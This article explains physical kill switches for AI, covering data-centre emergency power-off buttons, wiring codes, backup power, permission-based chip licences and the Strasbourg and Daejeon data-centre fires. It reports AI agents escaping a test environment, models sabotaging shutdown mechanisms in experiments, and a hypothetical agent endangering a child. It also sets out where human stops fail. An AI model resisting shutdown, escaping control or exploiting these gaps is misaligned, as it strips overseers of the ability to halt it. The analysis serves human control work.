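# Physical kill switches for AI in data centres, edge systems, phones and personal computers

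## What a physical stop is and where it can act

A physical stop is a control that halts an AI system by acting on its power, cabling or circuitry, without relying on the system's own software. Examples include the red button on the wall of a data hall and the power cord of an office server. Engineers fitted such controls to trains, factory machines and escalators long before anyone built an AI system. The idea returned to politics in 2026. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By the autumn, politicians in Washington and California were calling for an AI "kill switch".

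The term "kill switch" covers far more than physical stops. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* describes it as a catch-all for any guardrail, in software or hardware, that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by AI agents. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing for businesses, applies it to any technical means of preventing access to a technology. In this broad sense, a kill switch is any means of disabling a system quickly, and a physical stop is the kind that works even when the software does not carry out a command to stop.

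The reason to bypass the software is that it may be the part that has gone wrong. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in September 2025 that much safety work happens in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware," according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. Some experiments support his worry. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues gave tasks to thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish the task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The settings were contrived, however, and the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios.

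However, Perez also points out that a model only emits text, which an ordinary program has to turn into an action. An operator can stop that program by revoking a password, closing an account or severing a connection, whatever the model writes, so software controls will often be enough. A physical stop matters when the operator cannot trust the program or the machine it runs on. This happened in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

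### Other things called a kill switch

A software shutdown leaves the machines on but withholds their output. OpenAI announced one, called Control Room, in November 2026, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. Each research job registers with Control Room, receives an identification number and attaches it to every request for model output. The inference engine, the program that runs the model on the chips, checks the number with Control Room before it answers. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the engine refuses its further requests, though the job's own code keeps running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers change their job code all the time, whereas the engine has a few uniform code paths. That is a sensible place for it, but the shutdown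 still works only if the engine makes the check.

In law and in much of the press, "kill switch" means the authority to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security that authority, though the bill was still in committee in the US House in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a California panel recommended a similar power for the state. Such an order has no effect until somebody with access to the system carries it out. In other cases, the technical means exists but nobody has the authority to use it. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded AI incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept. Where a stop was possible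 but absent, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to act, while cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means.

A physical stop does not delete the stored model or any other data. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes an off-switch from a kill switch because an operator can save the data of a system that is switched off, but not of one that has been deleted. Courts and agencies can already order companies to delete models.

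### From the user to the power supply

Most people use AI through a hosted model, meaning one that runs in data centres and is accessed over a network. When someone types a question into a chat app on a phone, the phone sends the text by Wi-Fi or mobile signal to a carrier, which passes it over fibre-optic links to the provider's data centre. Front-end servers there check the account and forward the question to a server that holds a copy of the model. That server contains several accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Their memory holds the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and the chips use these to compute the answer piece by piece. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

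Electricity reaches the same chips from the public grid or from generators on the site. It passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that keeps the equipment running when mains power fails, until the generators start. Cables then carry it to the racks and servers. Somebody could break the chain at seven places.

| Place | How to cut it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
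| User's device | Switch it off or disconnect it | The model, and any task already under way on the provider's servers |
| Outside network | Unplug the router, or have the carrier block the route | The model, for everyone with another route to it |
| The site's network links | Disconnect the fibre | All computation inside the building |
| Server | Pull its power cords, or switch it off remotely | Other servers, which may take over its work |
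| Accelerator | Remove its power, or withhold a permission it needs | The rest of the server |
| Data hall | Press the emergency power-off (EPO), a button or circuit that removes power from the equipment in the hall | Other halls and other sites |
| The site's supply | Disconnect the mains and disable the batteries and generators | Copies at other sites |

The closer a cut is to the power source, and the further from the user, the more it stops, including things that nobody meant to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers how states could check one another's compliance, notes that an emergency shutdown of a site has to cover backup power as well as the primary supply, and that it would also take down any important non-AI computing in the same building. It therefore advises against housing such computing with AI. A narrower option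 is to unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest powered, with cameras or inspectors to confirm the disconnection.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a stop on the scale of one building "could be trivially easy". This applies to someone on site with the keys. An operator elsewhere would use out-of-band management, in which a small separate controller can power a computer on or off remotely, whatever its main system is doing. The controller acts on the power circuit, so the main system cannot block the command. But the controller runs its own software and is reachable over a network, so an intruder might be able to get in through it.

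### The same question on a laptop

Someone with a reasonably powerful laptop can instead put the question to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A program loads the weights from the laptop's drive into memory, the processor or graphics chip computes the answer, and the text appears on the screen, all without a carrier or provider.

Disconnecting the network does not stop the model, although an agent built on it would lose access to websites and outside services. Unplugging the machine from the mains does not stop the model until the battery runs down. The power key is the useful control, since holding it down for several seconds forces most laptops off, even when the operating system has frozen. Much of this also applies to edge systems, which are devices or small servers that run an AI model where it is used, outside a data centre, such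 as a camera that recognises faces on its own chip.

Mondaq concludes that local devices are harder to shut down than hosted models, because a distant party needs access to the device to send the command, and the user may have modified the device to ignore it. This is true for a government or a supplier, but a local device is easier to stop for the person using it, who can stop it in seconds and has no way to stop a hosted model.

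### What a power cut leaves behind

Cutting the power stops the computation and clears working memory, including any unfinished answer and the loaded copy of the weights. The copy on the drive or storage server survives, and whoever controls it can reload the model once the power returns. A mistaken power cut therefore does far less damage than a mistaken deletion. But a cut only delays use of the model and does not remove it, since anyone with access to the storage can copy the weights to another machine.

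The cut also does not reach copies elsewhere. The Indian Express (2026) points out that AI systems run across many data centres, with backup systems that preserve workloads in an outage. Open-weight models are also stored on private machines that nobody has listed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists finding the hardware a rogue system is running on as one of the tasks of an emergency shutdown; if the system is confined to data centres, switching it off is relatively straightforward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the simple off-switch argument: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, it must be in components they can reach, and interrupting it must not create a greater hazard. All three can hold for a system with clear boundaries and a rehearsed shutdown procedure.

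An agent may outlast the model it was using. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the harness, the small program that gives a model its memory and sends it requests, can switch to another company's model when the first is shut down. He thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong where the operator knows which machine runs the harness, since cutting that machine's power stops the harness too, but it is fair for a harness with copies on many unknown computers. Stopping an agent also leaves in place whatever it has already started, such as scheduled tasks and instructions to other systems.

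*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats shutdown as unfinished engineering. It defines an off-switch as "a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system", which covers both software and hardware. The difficulties it lists include that systems are distributed and that something else must take over critical tasks, such as driving, after a shutdown. It identifies the key challenge as implementing reliable mechanisms and integrating them into systems, and also raises the possibility that a system will act to prevent humans from shutting it down.

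Cutting the power helps most with that last difficulty and hardly at all with distribution or handover. A car that loses all power at speed is not in a safe state. An emergency stop, a control that brings a machine to a safe halt, may therefore need to keep the power on briefly while the machine brakes.

### Four questions to put to any stop

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when their use would be justified. Justification is a matter for law. The rest turns on how somebody builds the control and where they put it, and four questions bring out the differences between one control and another:

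1. What does it cut?
2. Who must be able to reach it, and how fast?
3. Who must be unable to use it, or to disable it?
4. If the control itself fails, does the system stop or continue?

Whether the people present can reach a stop is easy to overlook. In one scenario in Perez, an AI agent lets a connected kitchen oven overheat while only a child is present. The child has no account with the service, and the oven has no mechanical stop that a bystander could use.

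Yet a control that any bystander can use is also open to pranksters and saboteurs. Even the escalator button, about the simplest physical stop there is, has this problem. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station near Boston trapped Steven McCluskey by his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign caused the faster response, but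 they show how much a few minutes' delay can matter.

There are ways to reduce the conflict. London's railway byelaws punish anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause, though it may be impossible to establish who pressed a button that everyone can reach. Putting a fire alarm behind a pane of glass delays an honest user by a second and deters casual misuse. In a server room, where a false press can interrupt service for thousands of customers, an operator may prefer to keep the button behind a locked door, but someone who smells smoke may then be unable to reach it.

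Protective hardware can guard against someone disabling a control, which is a separate danger from misusing it. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has interfered with the device. A tamper-resistant casing makes interference hard, and a tamper-responsive circuit reacts to it, for instance by erasing a key that the device needs.

### Stop signals and renewed permissions

When a control fails, the result depends largely on whether it works by sending a stop signal or by withholding permission. A system with a stop signal runs until the command arrives, so it keeps running if the cable is broken, an attacker blocks the message, or the only person who knew the procedure is asleep. A system that needs renewed permission stops when the permission no longer arrives. This is a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressing. Perez notes that many process plants follow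 the same logic, so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards its safe state. Software can work this way too. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines deny every request.

The equivalent for accelerators would be a usage licence, a signed permission that a chip needs in order to keep working and that covers a limited time or amount of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that slow down or stop working when nobody renews the licence.

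The length of the permission determines how quickly such a control can act. If the issuer declines to renew a permission of length T, the system may run for up to T after the decision, and for T/2 on average if the decision falls at a random moment. A thirty-day licence could therefore leave a dangerous system running for a month. A one-minute permission would stop it within a minute, but any fault at the issuer that lasted longer than a minute would also stop every honest user, including a hospital in the middle of a task. Control Room has a similar but shorter delay of up to 35 seconds when stopping a job, because a cache stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests.

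## The emergency power-off button inside a data centre

The emergency power-off (EPO) button, usually red and near a door, is the simplest kind of stop signal. Engineers designed it for fires, because fire crews want the current off before they tackle burning equipment. EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, an article in a trade magazine for electrical engineers, describes the aim as turning an electrical fire into an ordinary one that firefighters can safely put out. The button will also stop an AI model running in the hall, but the people who wrote its rules were concerned with smoke and electric shock.

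### From the button to the racks

The button carries almost none of the hall's power. It operates larger switches, which may be in another room. US rules have separate names for the two parts: the button is a remote disconnect control, and the switch that breaks the circuit is the disconnecting means. In a typical installation, one press has these effects:

1. The button closes a low-voltage control circuit.
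2. Current in that circuit reaches a shunt trip, a coil that throws a circuit breaker open. The breakers are often in the power distribution units (PDUs), the cabinets that divide the supply among the racks. Johnston (2022), in *Requirements for Dedicated IT Rooms*, notes that PDUs usually come with a shunt trip, which makes the rule easy to meet.
3. A parallel signal makes the UPS shut off its output and disconnects its batteries. Without this step, the UPS would respond as it does to any mains failure and go on feeding the racks.
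4. The air conditioning that serves the hall stops and dampers close in the ducts, so that moving air does not feed the fire or spread smoke.

Pressing the button may shut off the whole room or only one zone, a physically distinct area with its own power and cooling. Some circuits can stay live, such as lighting, which firefighters need, and the cables that feed the power distribution units, according to EC&M. The site's generators and grid connection also remain available to other halls.

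Batteries inside the racks are easier to overlook. UL Solutions' *NFPA 75-2024* (2024), an analysis by a safety-certification company, reports that more kinds of computing equipment now contain their own batteries, partly to allow servers an orderly shutdown. A draft of the US rules, NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024), requires the disconnect to separate UPS batteries from their load, but exempts sources of 750 volt-amperes or less, about enough for one ordinary server. A rack of AI servers can draw 30 kilowatts, about forty times as much, so the exemption would not cover a battery big enough to power the rack. If the installer forgets to connect such a battery to the EPO, the chips will keep computing after the button is pressed until the battery runs down.

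The control wiring can also fail. A shunt trip needs current to open the breaker, so a cut wire disables the button, and staff may not notice until the next test. An undervoltage release lets the breaker stay closed only while control current flows, so a broken wire shuts the hall down.

None of this needs software if the wires run directly from the button to the breakers, but networked building controls would make it depend on software again. NFPA (2026) collected proposals for the next edition of NFPA 75, the US fire standard for computer rooms. In one, Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers suggests separating the networks for electrical and cooling controls from customers' systems. In another, Oleg Tsyganok of AIM-SAFENET suggests that the standard mention an AI-driven system that can isolate the power by itself when its sensors detect a hazard. Such a system would add a way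 to stop the hall, but faulty software could also stop it by mistake.

### When the rules require a button

The National Electrical Code (NEC) is a model set of wiring rules that US states and cities adopt into law. Its publisher is the National Fire Protection Association, or NFPA. The code does not require an EPO in every data hall. Article 645, which covers rooms for information technology equipment, offers designers a trade. They may use more relaxed wiring methods, mainly for cables under a raised floor, if the room meets six conditions:

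- It has a means of disconnecting the power and cooling that complies with section 645.10.
- It has its own cooling system, or dampers that seal it off from a shared one.
- The computing and communications equipment has a safety listing.
- Only people needed to operate and maintain the equipment have access.
- Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate it from the rest of the building.
- It contains only electrical equipment and wiring connected with its operation.

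A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules throughout can ignore the whole article, including the button.

| How the room is built | Does it need a remote power-off control? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wiring rules throughout | No |
| Relaxed wiring under Article 645 | Yes, for the whole room or by zone |
| Relaxed wiring, for a "critical operations data system" | No, if the operator meets five further conditions |

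For years, the wording of Article 645 made it look compulsory. The 2011 edition made clear that it is optional, but the confusion continued. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who writes as jar546 admits enforcing the EPO rule for years without asking whether the designer had used the relaxed wiring. No designer ever raised the point. Some halls may therefore have a button that the code did not require.

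The same official finds that the draft 2026 edition moves the six conditions to a new section but still lets designers avoid the EPO requirement by not using Article 645. Caldwell (2025) reports in *NEC® CMP-12 Second Draft FINAL Ballot Results (A2025)* that every revision in the responsible panel's second draft passed its ballot. This option matters for new buildings because, according to Mission Critical Magazine, Article 645 is probably unnecessary where cables run overhead or there is no raised floor. A new AI hall with overhead cables on a concrete slab may well have no EPO.

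Where the rule applies, the control must be readily accessible to authorised staff and emergency responders in a fire. Until 2011 it had to be at the main exit doors. It can now be anywhere the local inspector approves, inside or outside the room. EC&M gives the example of a security centre staffed at all hours. The controls that cut power to the computers and to the cooling must be together and clearly marked, and one button may cut both.

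The exception for critical operations lets a data centre omit the button if it has other safeguards. NFPA's second draft for 2026 requires the operator to have an approved procedure for removing power and air movement, and to keep qualified staff continuously available to advise emergency crews. The room also needs smoke detection, a suitable fire suppression system and compliant cables under the floor. How many AI halls could use this exception is debatable. EC&M describes critical systems as those that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The operator of almost any commercial AI service could claim business continuity, though EC&M expects an emergency management director or someone similar to decide, with the inspector's approval. But a second article in the magazine, *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the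 NEC*, limits the exception to installations under Article 708, the code's separate rules for critical power systems.

Following a shutdown procedure takes longer than pressing a button. Suppose a hall has forty PDUs and a technician needs fifteen seconds to walk to each one and open its breaker. Cutting power to the whole hall would take ten minutes, compared with a second or two using an EPO. Opening a few large breakers upstream would be quicker, if the technician knows which ones feed the hall and has access to them.

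According to UL Solutions, local jurisdictions adopt the NFPA 75 standard and insurers use it to approve computer rooms. The NEC also refers designers to it for advice on preventing accidental use of the disconnect. Its application depends on a documented risk assessment, so the results vary from site to site. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire-protection company, argues that operators often carry out these assessments poorly and has proposed replacing them with fixed thresholds, with AI halls specifically in mind. The standard would apply to any room that is larger than 1,000 square feet, draws at least 500 kilowatts in total, or contains a rack that draws at least 30 kilowatts.

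State rules can differ. *Disconnecting Means*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires a way to cut power to all electronic equipment in an information technology room and to the room's dedicated cooling. A designer who has avoided Article 645 should still check local law before leaving out the button.

### Why operators leave it out

Operators dislike the EPO mainly because it causes unplanned shutdowns. EC&M cites data from AFCOM (an association of data-centre managers), the Uptime Institute (which studies data-centre reliability) and other industry studies showing that the EPO caused almost ten times as many disruptions as it had legitimate uses. The common causes of these shutdowns were human error, faulty wiring, deliberate sabotage and short circuits during maintenance. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers "dread"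 EPO stations and see them as single points of failure.

The figure comes from an industry that pays for the outages, and one of the article's two writers worked for Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment to data centres. It is also a ratio, given without the number of incidents. Electrical fires that call for an EPO are rare, so ten times a small number may still be small, and a single justified press might save a building or a life. Still, the causes are plausible, since a short circuit across the button's contacts activates a shunt trip just as a real press does.

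If someone presses the button by mistake, recovery can take hours. Staff must first confirm that there is no fire. They then reset the breakers, restart the cooling and bring the racks back in stages, since starting everything together could overload the supply. Servers have to check their storage and reload the model weights. A training run also loses all progress since its last checkpoint, the saved copy from which it can resume. If checkpoints are an hour apart, an unplanned power cut wipes out an average of half an hour of work on every chip in the run.

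David Greenwald, a fire-protection engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in his comments on NFPA 75 that downtime could cost several million dollars a day. Others may also depend on the same hall. Griffith gives the example of a hospital whose electronic health records are on servers outside its campus.

### Covers, delays and second steps

Since 2011, the NEC has expressly allowed extra means of preventing unintentional operation, but installers were already using them. EC&M describes a breakaway lock, which prevents accidental presses but gives way to deliberate force. A hinged cover works similarly, and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover gives a guard a chance to intervene. Clear signs help keep visitors from mistaking the EPO for the button that opens the door.

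Delays and two-step designs give more protection against unwanted shutdowns. With a delay, the first press sounds a warning and the power goes off after, say, ten seconds unless someone cancels. Staff can then cancel a mistaken press, but a saboteur who wants the hall to keep running can also cancel a genuine one. Two-step designs require a key and a press, or two buttons pressed together. Two buttons within one person's reach prevent accidents but don't stop someone who intends harm. Placing them several metres apart makes the control a two-person job, so a technician alone in a smoke-filled hall could not use it, and an inspector could reasonably object that it is not readily accessible in a fire.

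Dividing a hall into zones, each with its own power-off button, reduces the damage from a false press without making the buttons harder to use. If a hall of 400 racks has four equal zones, a mistaken press shuts down 100 racks instead of all 400. However, anyone who wants to shut down the whole hall has to know there are four buttons and press each one.

### Who can reach the button

A large data centre usually has several barriers between the street and the racks. A visitor passes a fence and a guarded gate, a badge reader at the building entrance, and then an entry lock, a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Another badge reader controls the hall itself, and in a shared building each tenant's racks may be inside a locked wire cage. Some operators also require people to enter sensitive areas in pairs. A button on the hall's inside wall is behind all of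 these except the cage, while one in the security centre is behind fewer of them but is operated by people who cannot see the racks.

Hall technicians can reach the button fastest, because they pass through the barriers as part of a normal shift and may already be a few steps away. But they look after hardware, and from the aisle they can't tell a server running a dangerous agent from one doing harmless work. Somebody who can see what the model is doing has to tell them which hall to stop.

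Security staff are on duty at night, when there may be few technicians in the building, and can usually open most doors. If the power-off button is in their office, they will be the ones to press it. They then need a way to check that an order to do so is genuine. Otherwise, a stranger could shut down the hall by telephoning and claiming an emergency.

**The landlord of a shared site** typically runs the power and cooling and therefore controls the emergency power-off (EPO) button, while the tenants own the servers. A tenant's cage keeps other people away from its servers but doesn't prevent the button from cutting their power. A tenant also can't assume that the landlord will press the button on request, because doing so may cut off every other tenant in the zone, and the landlord has promised them power.

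**The cloud company**, which rents out computing capacity over the network, may own the building and employ the technicians. In that case it controls both the button and the remote switches on individual servers, and would normally try the switches first because they affect fewer customers. If it leases the space, it has to ask the landlord.

**The cloud customer** cannot enter the data centre, and may know only the region where its work runs, not the building. It can shut down its own rented machines through the cloud company's software or phone for help.

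**An AI developer** that owns its data centre decides whether to fit an EPO and who may use it. If it rents its chips, it has no more physical access than any other customer, even though its staff are the most likely to recognise that a model is misbehaving. They have to go through the cloud company, and perhaps a landlord, to reach someone in the hall. A developer that wants to rely on a physical stop would have to write this chain of contacts into its contracts and rehearse using it.

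The rules are written for firefighters, but firefighters arrive without access badges. EC&M warns that the self-locking doors common in these rooms can slow first responders down, and that equipment on battery backup stays live after someone shuts off the main panel. This is why the exception for critical operations requires qualified staff who can advise the crew. Firefighters would press the button for a fire, but they can't judge whether a model is dangerous and would need someone else to make that decision.

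### An illustrative case: one button, twelve halls

Suppose a developer serves a model from twelve identical halls, three in each of four regions, and each hall runs at 60% of capacity. The total demand is 12 × 0.6, or 7.2 halls' worth of work. These figures are invented.

When a technician presses the emergency power-off (EPO) button in one hall, the answers in progress there are cut off. Routing software detects that the hall has stopped responding and sends new requests to the other eleven, which now share 7.2 halls' worth of work and run at about 65% of capacity. Some users have to ask their question again, but most notice nothing. Even if the software keeps traffic within the region, the two remaining halls there can handle its 1.8 halls' worth of work by running at 90% of capacity.

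In general, a service with n halls at utilisation u has enough capacity until it loses more than n(1 − u) of them. With twelve halls at 60% utilisation, that is 4.8, so four halls can lose power without a shortage. Losing a fifth leaves seven halls with 7.2 halls' worth of work, and the service slows down or turns some requests away. It stops completely only when the button has been pressed in all twelve halls. If each press has a 95% chance of happening on time, and the chances are independent, the probability that all twelve succeed is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The redundancy that keeps the service running when a transformer fails also keeps the model running when someone cuts the power to a hall. Stopping a model spread out like this through its serving software is far quicker, as long as that software still works as intended.

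Pressing the button is much more effective against a job that runs in a single hall. A large training run often does, and because its chips constantly exchange results, losing even one zone can halt the rest. The button is also more effective against an agent being tested on a known group of servers. In both cases, the developer has to know the location before the emergency starts, since looking it up could take longer than walking to the button.

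### Adding keyholders

An operator can shorten the response time by letting more people use the button, but each of them could also misuse it. EC&M lists deliberate sabotage among the common causes of unplanned shutdowns. Barriers do little to stop an insider, who has a valid badge.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how the benefit and the risk grow with the number of keyholders. Suppose each keyholder is between zero and twenty minutes from the button, with every time in that range equally likely. With n keyholders, the nearest arrives after 20 ÷ (n + 1) minutes on average. Suppose each also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sabotaging the hall in a given year.

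| Keyholders | Average wait for the first | Average wait for two | Yearly chance that at least one is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | Not possible | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 9 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.9% |

Increasing the number of keyholders from one to three cuts the wait from ten minutes to five. Increasing it from three to nine cuts the wait to two minutes but triples the risk of sabotage. Requiring two of the nine to act together doubles the wait to four minutes but stops a lone saboteur from using the button. A saboteur could still cut a cable or open a breaker by hand, so the two-person rule has to cover access to the electrical rooms too.

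Four minutes may be acceptable for stopping a model, where someone has to confirm the decision anyway, but it is too long for a person standing beside a burning rack. An operator could therefore keep a button for each zone that one person can press in a fire, and require two people to shut down the whole hall.

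## Cutting power to a whole data centre site

The emergency button in one hall leaves the other halls running, and disconnecting the whole site from the grid usually stops nothing, because operators build data centres to keep running without grid power. Anyone who wants to shut down a site also has to disable its backup power, which can take hours. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French hosting company OVH, and firefighters had to wait for the power to go off while the building burned. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official accident report, describes a data centre as self-sufficient in energy. To make one electrically safe, someone has to cut the main supply, disable the generators and discharge the batteries.

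### What happens when the grid supply fails

A large site takes power from the grid at high voltage, often over two separate lines in case one fails. Strasbourg had two 20-kilovolt lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and the current reaches the racks through the UPS. BEA-RI describes two ways a UPS can work. In the first, it continuously converts the grid's alternating current to direct current, which also charges the batteries, and then back to clean alternating current for the servers. In the second, the grid supplies the servers directly, and the UPS conditions the current only when its quality drops.

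In both designs, the batteries only have to power the servers until the generators reach full speed, which usually takes less than a minute, so a few minutes of charge is enough. Any model running on the servers keeps running without interruption.

After that, the limit is fuel. Take an invented but realistic site that draws 50 megawatts, with diesel generators that burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour and tanks that hold 650,000 litres. The generators use 13,500 litres an hour, so the site can run for about 48 hours without a delivery, and indefinitely with regular ones. If the operator switches off three quarters of the servers, the same fuel lasts up to eight days. Whoever chooses which servers stay on could use that fuel to keep running the model that the power cut was meant to stop.

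Some sites make their own power all the time, with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells, because a large enough grid connection can take years to get. Cutting such a site's grid connection may remove only its backup supply. If the gas comes by pipeline, there is no tank to run dry, so someone has to shut down the generators or close the gas valve.

### What to switch off, and in what order

Technicians disable the generators before opening the grid connection, because the generators are designed to start when the grid supply goes. After they open the connection, the site has only its batteries left.

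| Step | What to do | Who can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standby generators | Lock each one off at its control panel, or close its fuel valve | The site's electrical staff, in a yard, a plant building or on a roof |
| 2. Generators that run all the time | Shut them down and close the fuel supply | The plant's own operators, who may work for another company; the gas company, at a valve outside the fence |
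| 3. Grid connection | Open the breaker on every incoming line | The site's high-voltage staff, at the site's substation; the grid company, at its own substation upstream |
| 4. UPS | Open the output and battery breakers | The site's electrical staff, in the UPS and battery rooms |
| 5. Batteries inside racks | Disconnect them, or wait for them to run down | Hall technicians |
| 6. Final check | Test for voltage and padlock the breakers open | The site's electrical staff |

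Nearly every step needs the site's own electrical staff. Firefighters, police and government inspectors may have the authority to order a shutdown, but they would not know which of several similar cabinets to open, and high-voltage switching can kill an untrained person.

The first step can be slow if a site has many generators. A French state inspection report on Géorisques, a government website about environmental risks, lists 20 generators at a Global Switch data centre. If it takes two minutes to walk to each generator and lock it off, one technician would need 40 minutes and a team of four would need ten. A single switch that disables all the generators would cut this to seconds, but it would also let a saboteur easily remove the site's backup. If somebody left the switch on by mistake, the next grid failure would take the whole site down. The switch therefore needs an alarm that sounds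 for as long as it is on, and perhaps a second person to operate it.

Stopping the computers takes less time than making the building safe. Once the battery breakers are open, the servers have no power and the model stops, but the batteries are still charged, which is a hazard for firefighters using hoses. Shutdown times recorded during fires therefore overstate how long it would take to stop a model at an undamaged site with trained staff.

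### Strasbourg, March 2021

The fire began at almost the same time in two ground-floor rooms of the SBG2 building, one holding batteries and the other a UPS connected to them. One guard and two technicians were on duty. The guard found thick smoke within two minutes of the alarm. Firefighters arrived soon afterwards and saw electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room, according to the local fire service, quoted in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* The crews could not safely use large amounts of water until the current was off.

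BEA-RI gives these times for the night:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the local grid company |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVH disables the backup supply to SBG2 |
| 01:27 | The grid company's team arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH disables the backup supply to the other three working buildings |
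| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply remotely, at a substation upstream of the site |
| 02:14 | SBG2 still has current and is completely ablaze |
| 03:28 | The site has no current |

The grid cut came 52 minutes after the order, and the current was gone 98 minutes later. The second figure is uncertain, because the investigators also estimate that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud's data center fire* reports the fire service's account that cutting the power took nearly three hours, until 03:28, which is right if the count starts at the alarm. A summary of the same account on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, adds that the UPS inverters still had current in them even then.

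The delay happened mainly because the site had no general cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire. The substations on the site were close to the burning building. Before the grid company's team arrived, someone asked the company whether it could switch off the substation that fed SBG2. It said it could not, because the substation belonged to the customer. By the time the team arrived, the fire had made that substation impossible to approach. The team did not get permission to open the site's main connection, so the only remaining option was to cut power at the substation upstream.

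The backup equipment caused further delay. The generators would have started automatically when the grid supply was cut, even during a fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then kept supplying current, and nobody knew exactly how long they would last. The estimate was about twenty minutes after the grid and generators were off, which would have been around 02:10. Firefighters found current in the building a few minutes after that.

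Besides the delay, BEA-RI blames the fire's spread on a weak water supply, the lack of sprinklers, and a building design that let outside air flow through to cool the servers. Sprinklers could have put water on the fire before the power was off, without exposing anyone to a shock.

The investigators concluded that an operator must be able to disconnect its site without waiting for an outside company, and told OVH to rehearse doing so. OVH (2022) replied that fire services had visited all its sites within four months of the fire, and that it had rewritten its instructions for cutting the power to make them easier for firefighters to follow. It was also installing a remote cut-off for each zone. Remote operation matters because a control beside the equipment it cuts may be out of reach in an emergency. Separate cut-offs can keep the power on for customers in unaffected parts of a site, which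 is reasonable for a fire, but anyone who wants everything off has more controls to operate.

### Daejeon, September 2025

The South Korean government had a written procedure for cutting the power at its data centre in Daejeon, but the staff on duty did not carry it out during the fire of 26 September 2025. The fire started that evening while workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries from a server room on the fifth floor to the basement, to separate them from the servers.

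State auditors reported a year later that the workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected, according to Kim's (김) report for the Korean news agency Newspim, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The auditors concluded that the resulting sparks started the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that the contractor had passed the work through a chain of subcontracts to two firms not licensed to do it. Disconnecting the batteries, the fourth step in the table above, is itself dangerous when done by untrained people.

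The data centre had written an emergency manual for battery fires in October 2024, but the official in charge kept it on their own computer and never distributed it. Fire drills lasted about ten minutes and did not cover batteries, Kim reports. When the fire started, staff told their superiors and called the emergency services but did not cut the power as the manual required, according to the Segye Ilbo article *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*. The US wiring code lets some critical data centres replace the emergency button with an approved procedure. Daejeon is a warning about that exception, because seeing a button by the door at least reminds people that it is there.

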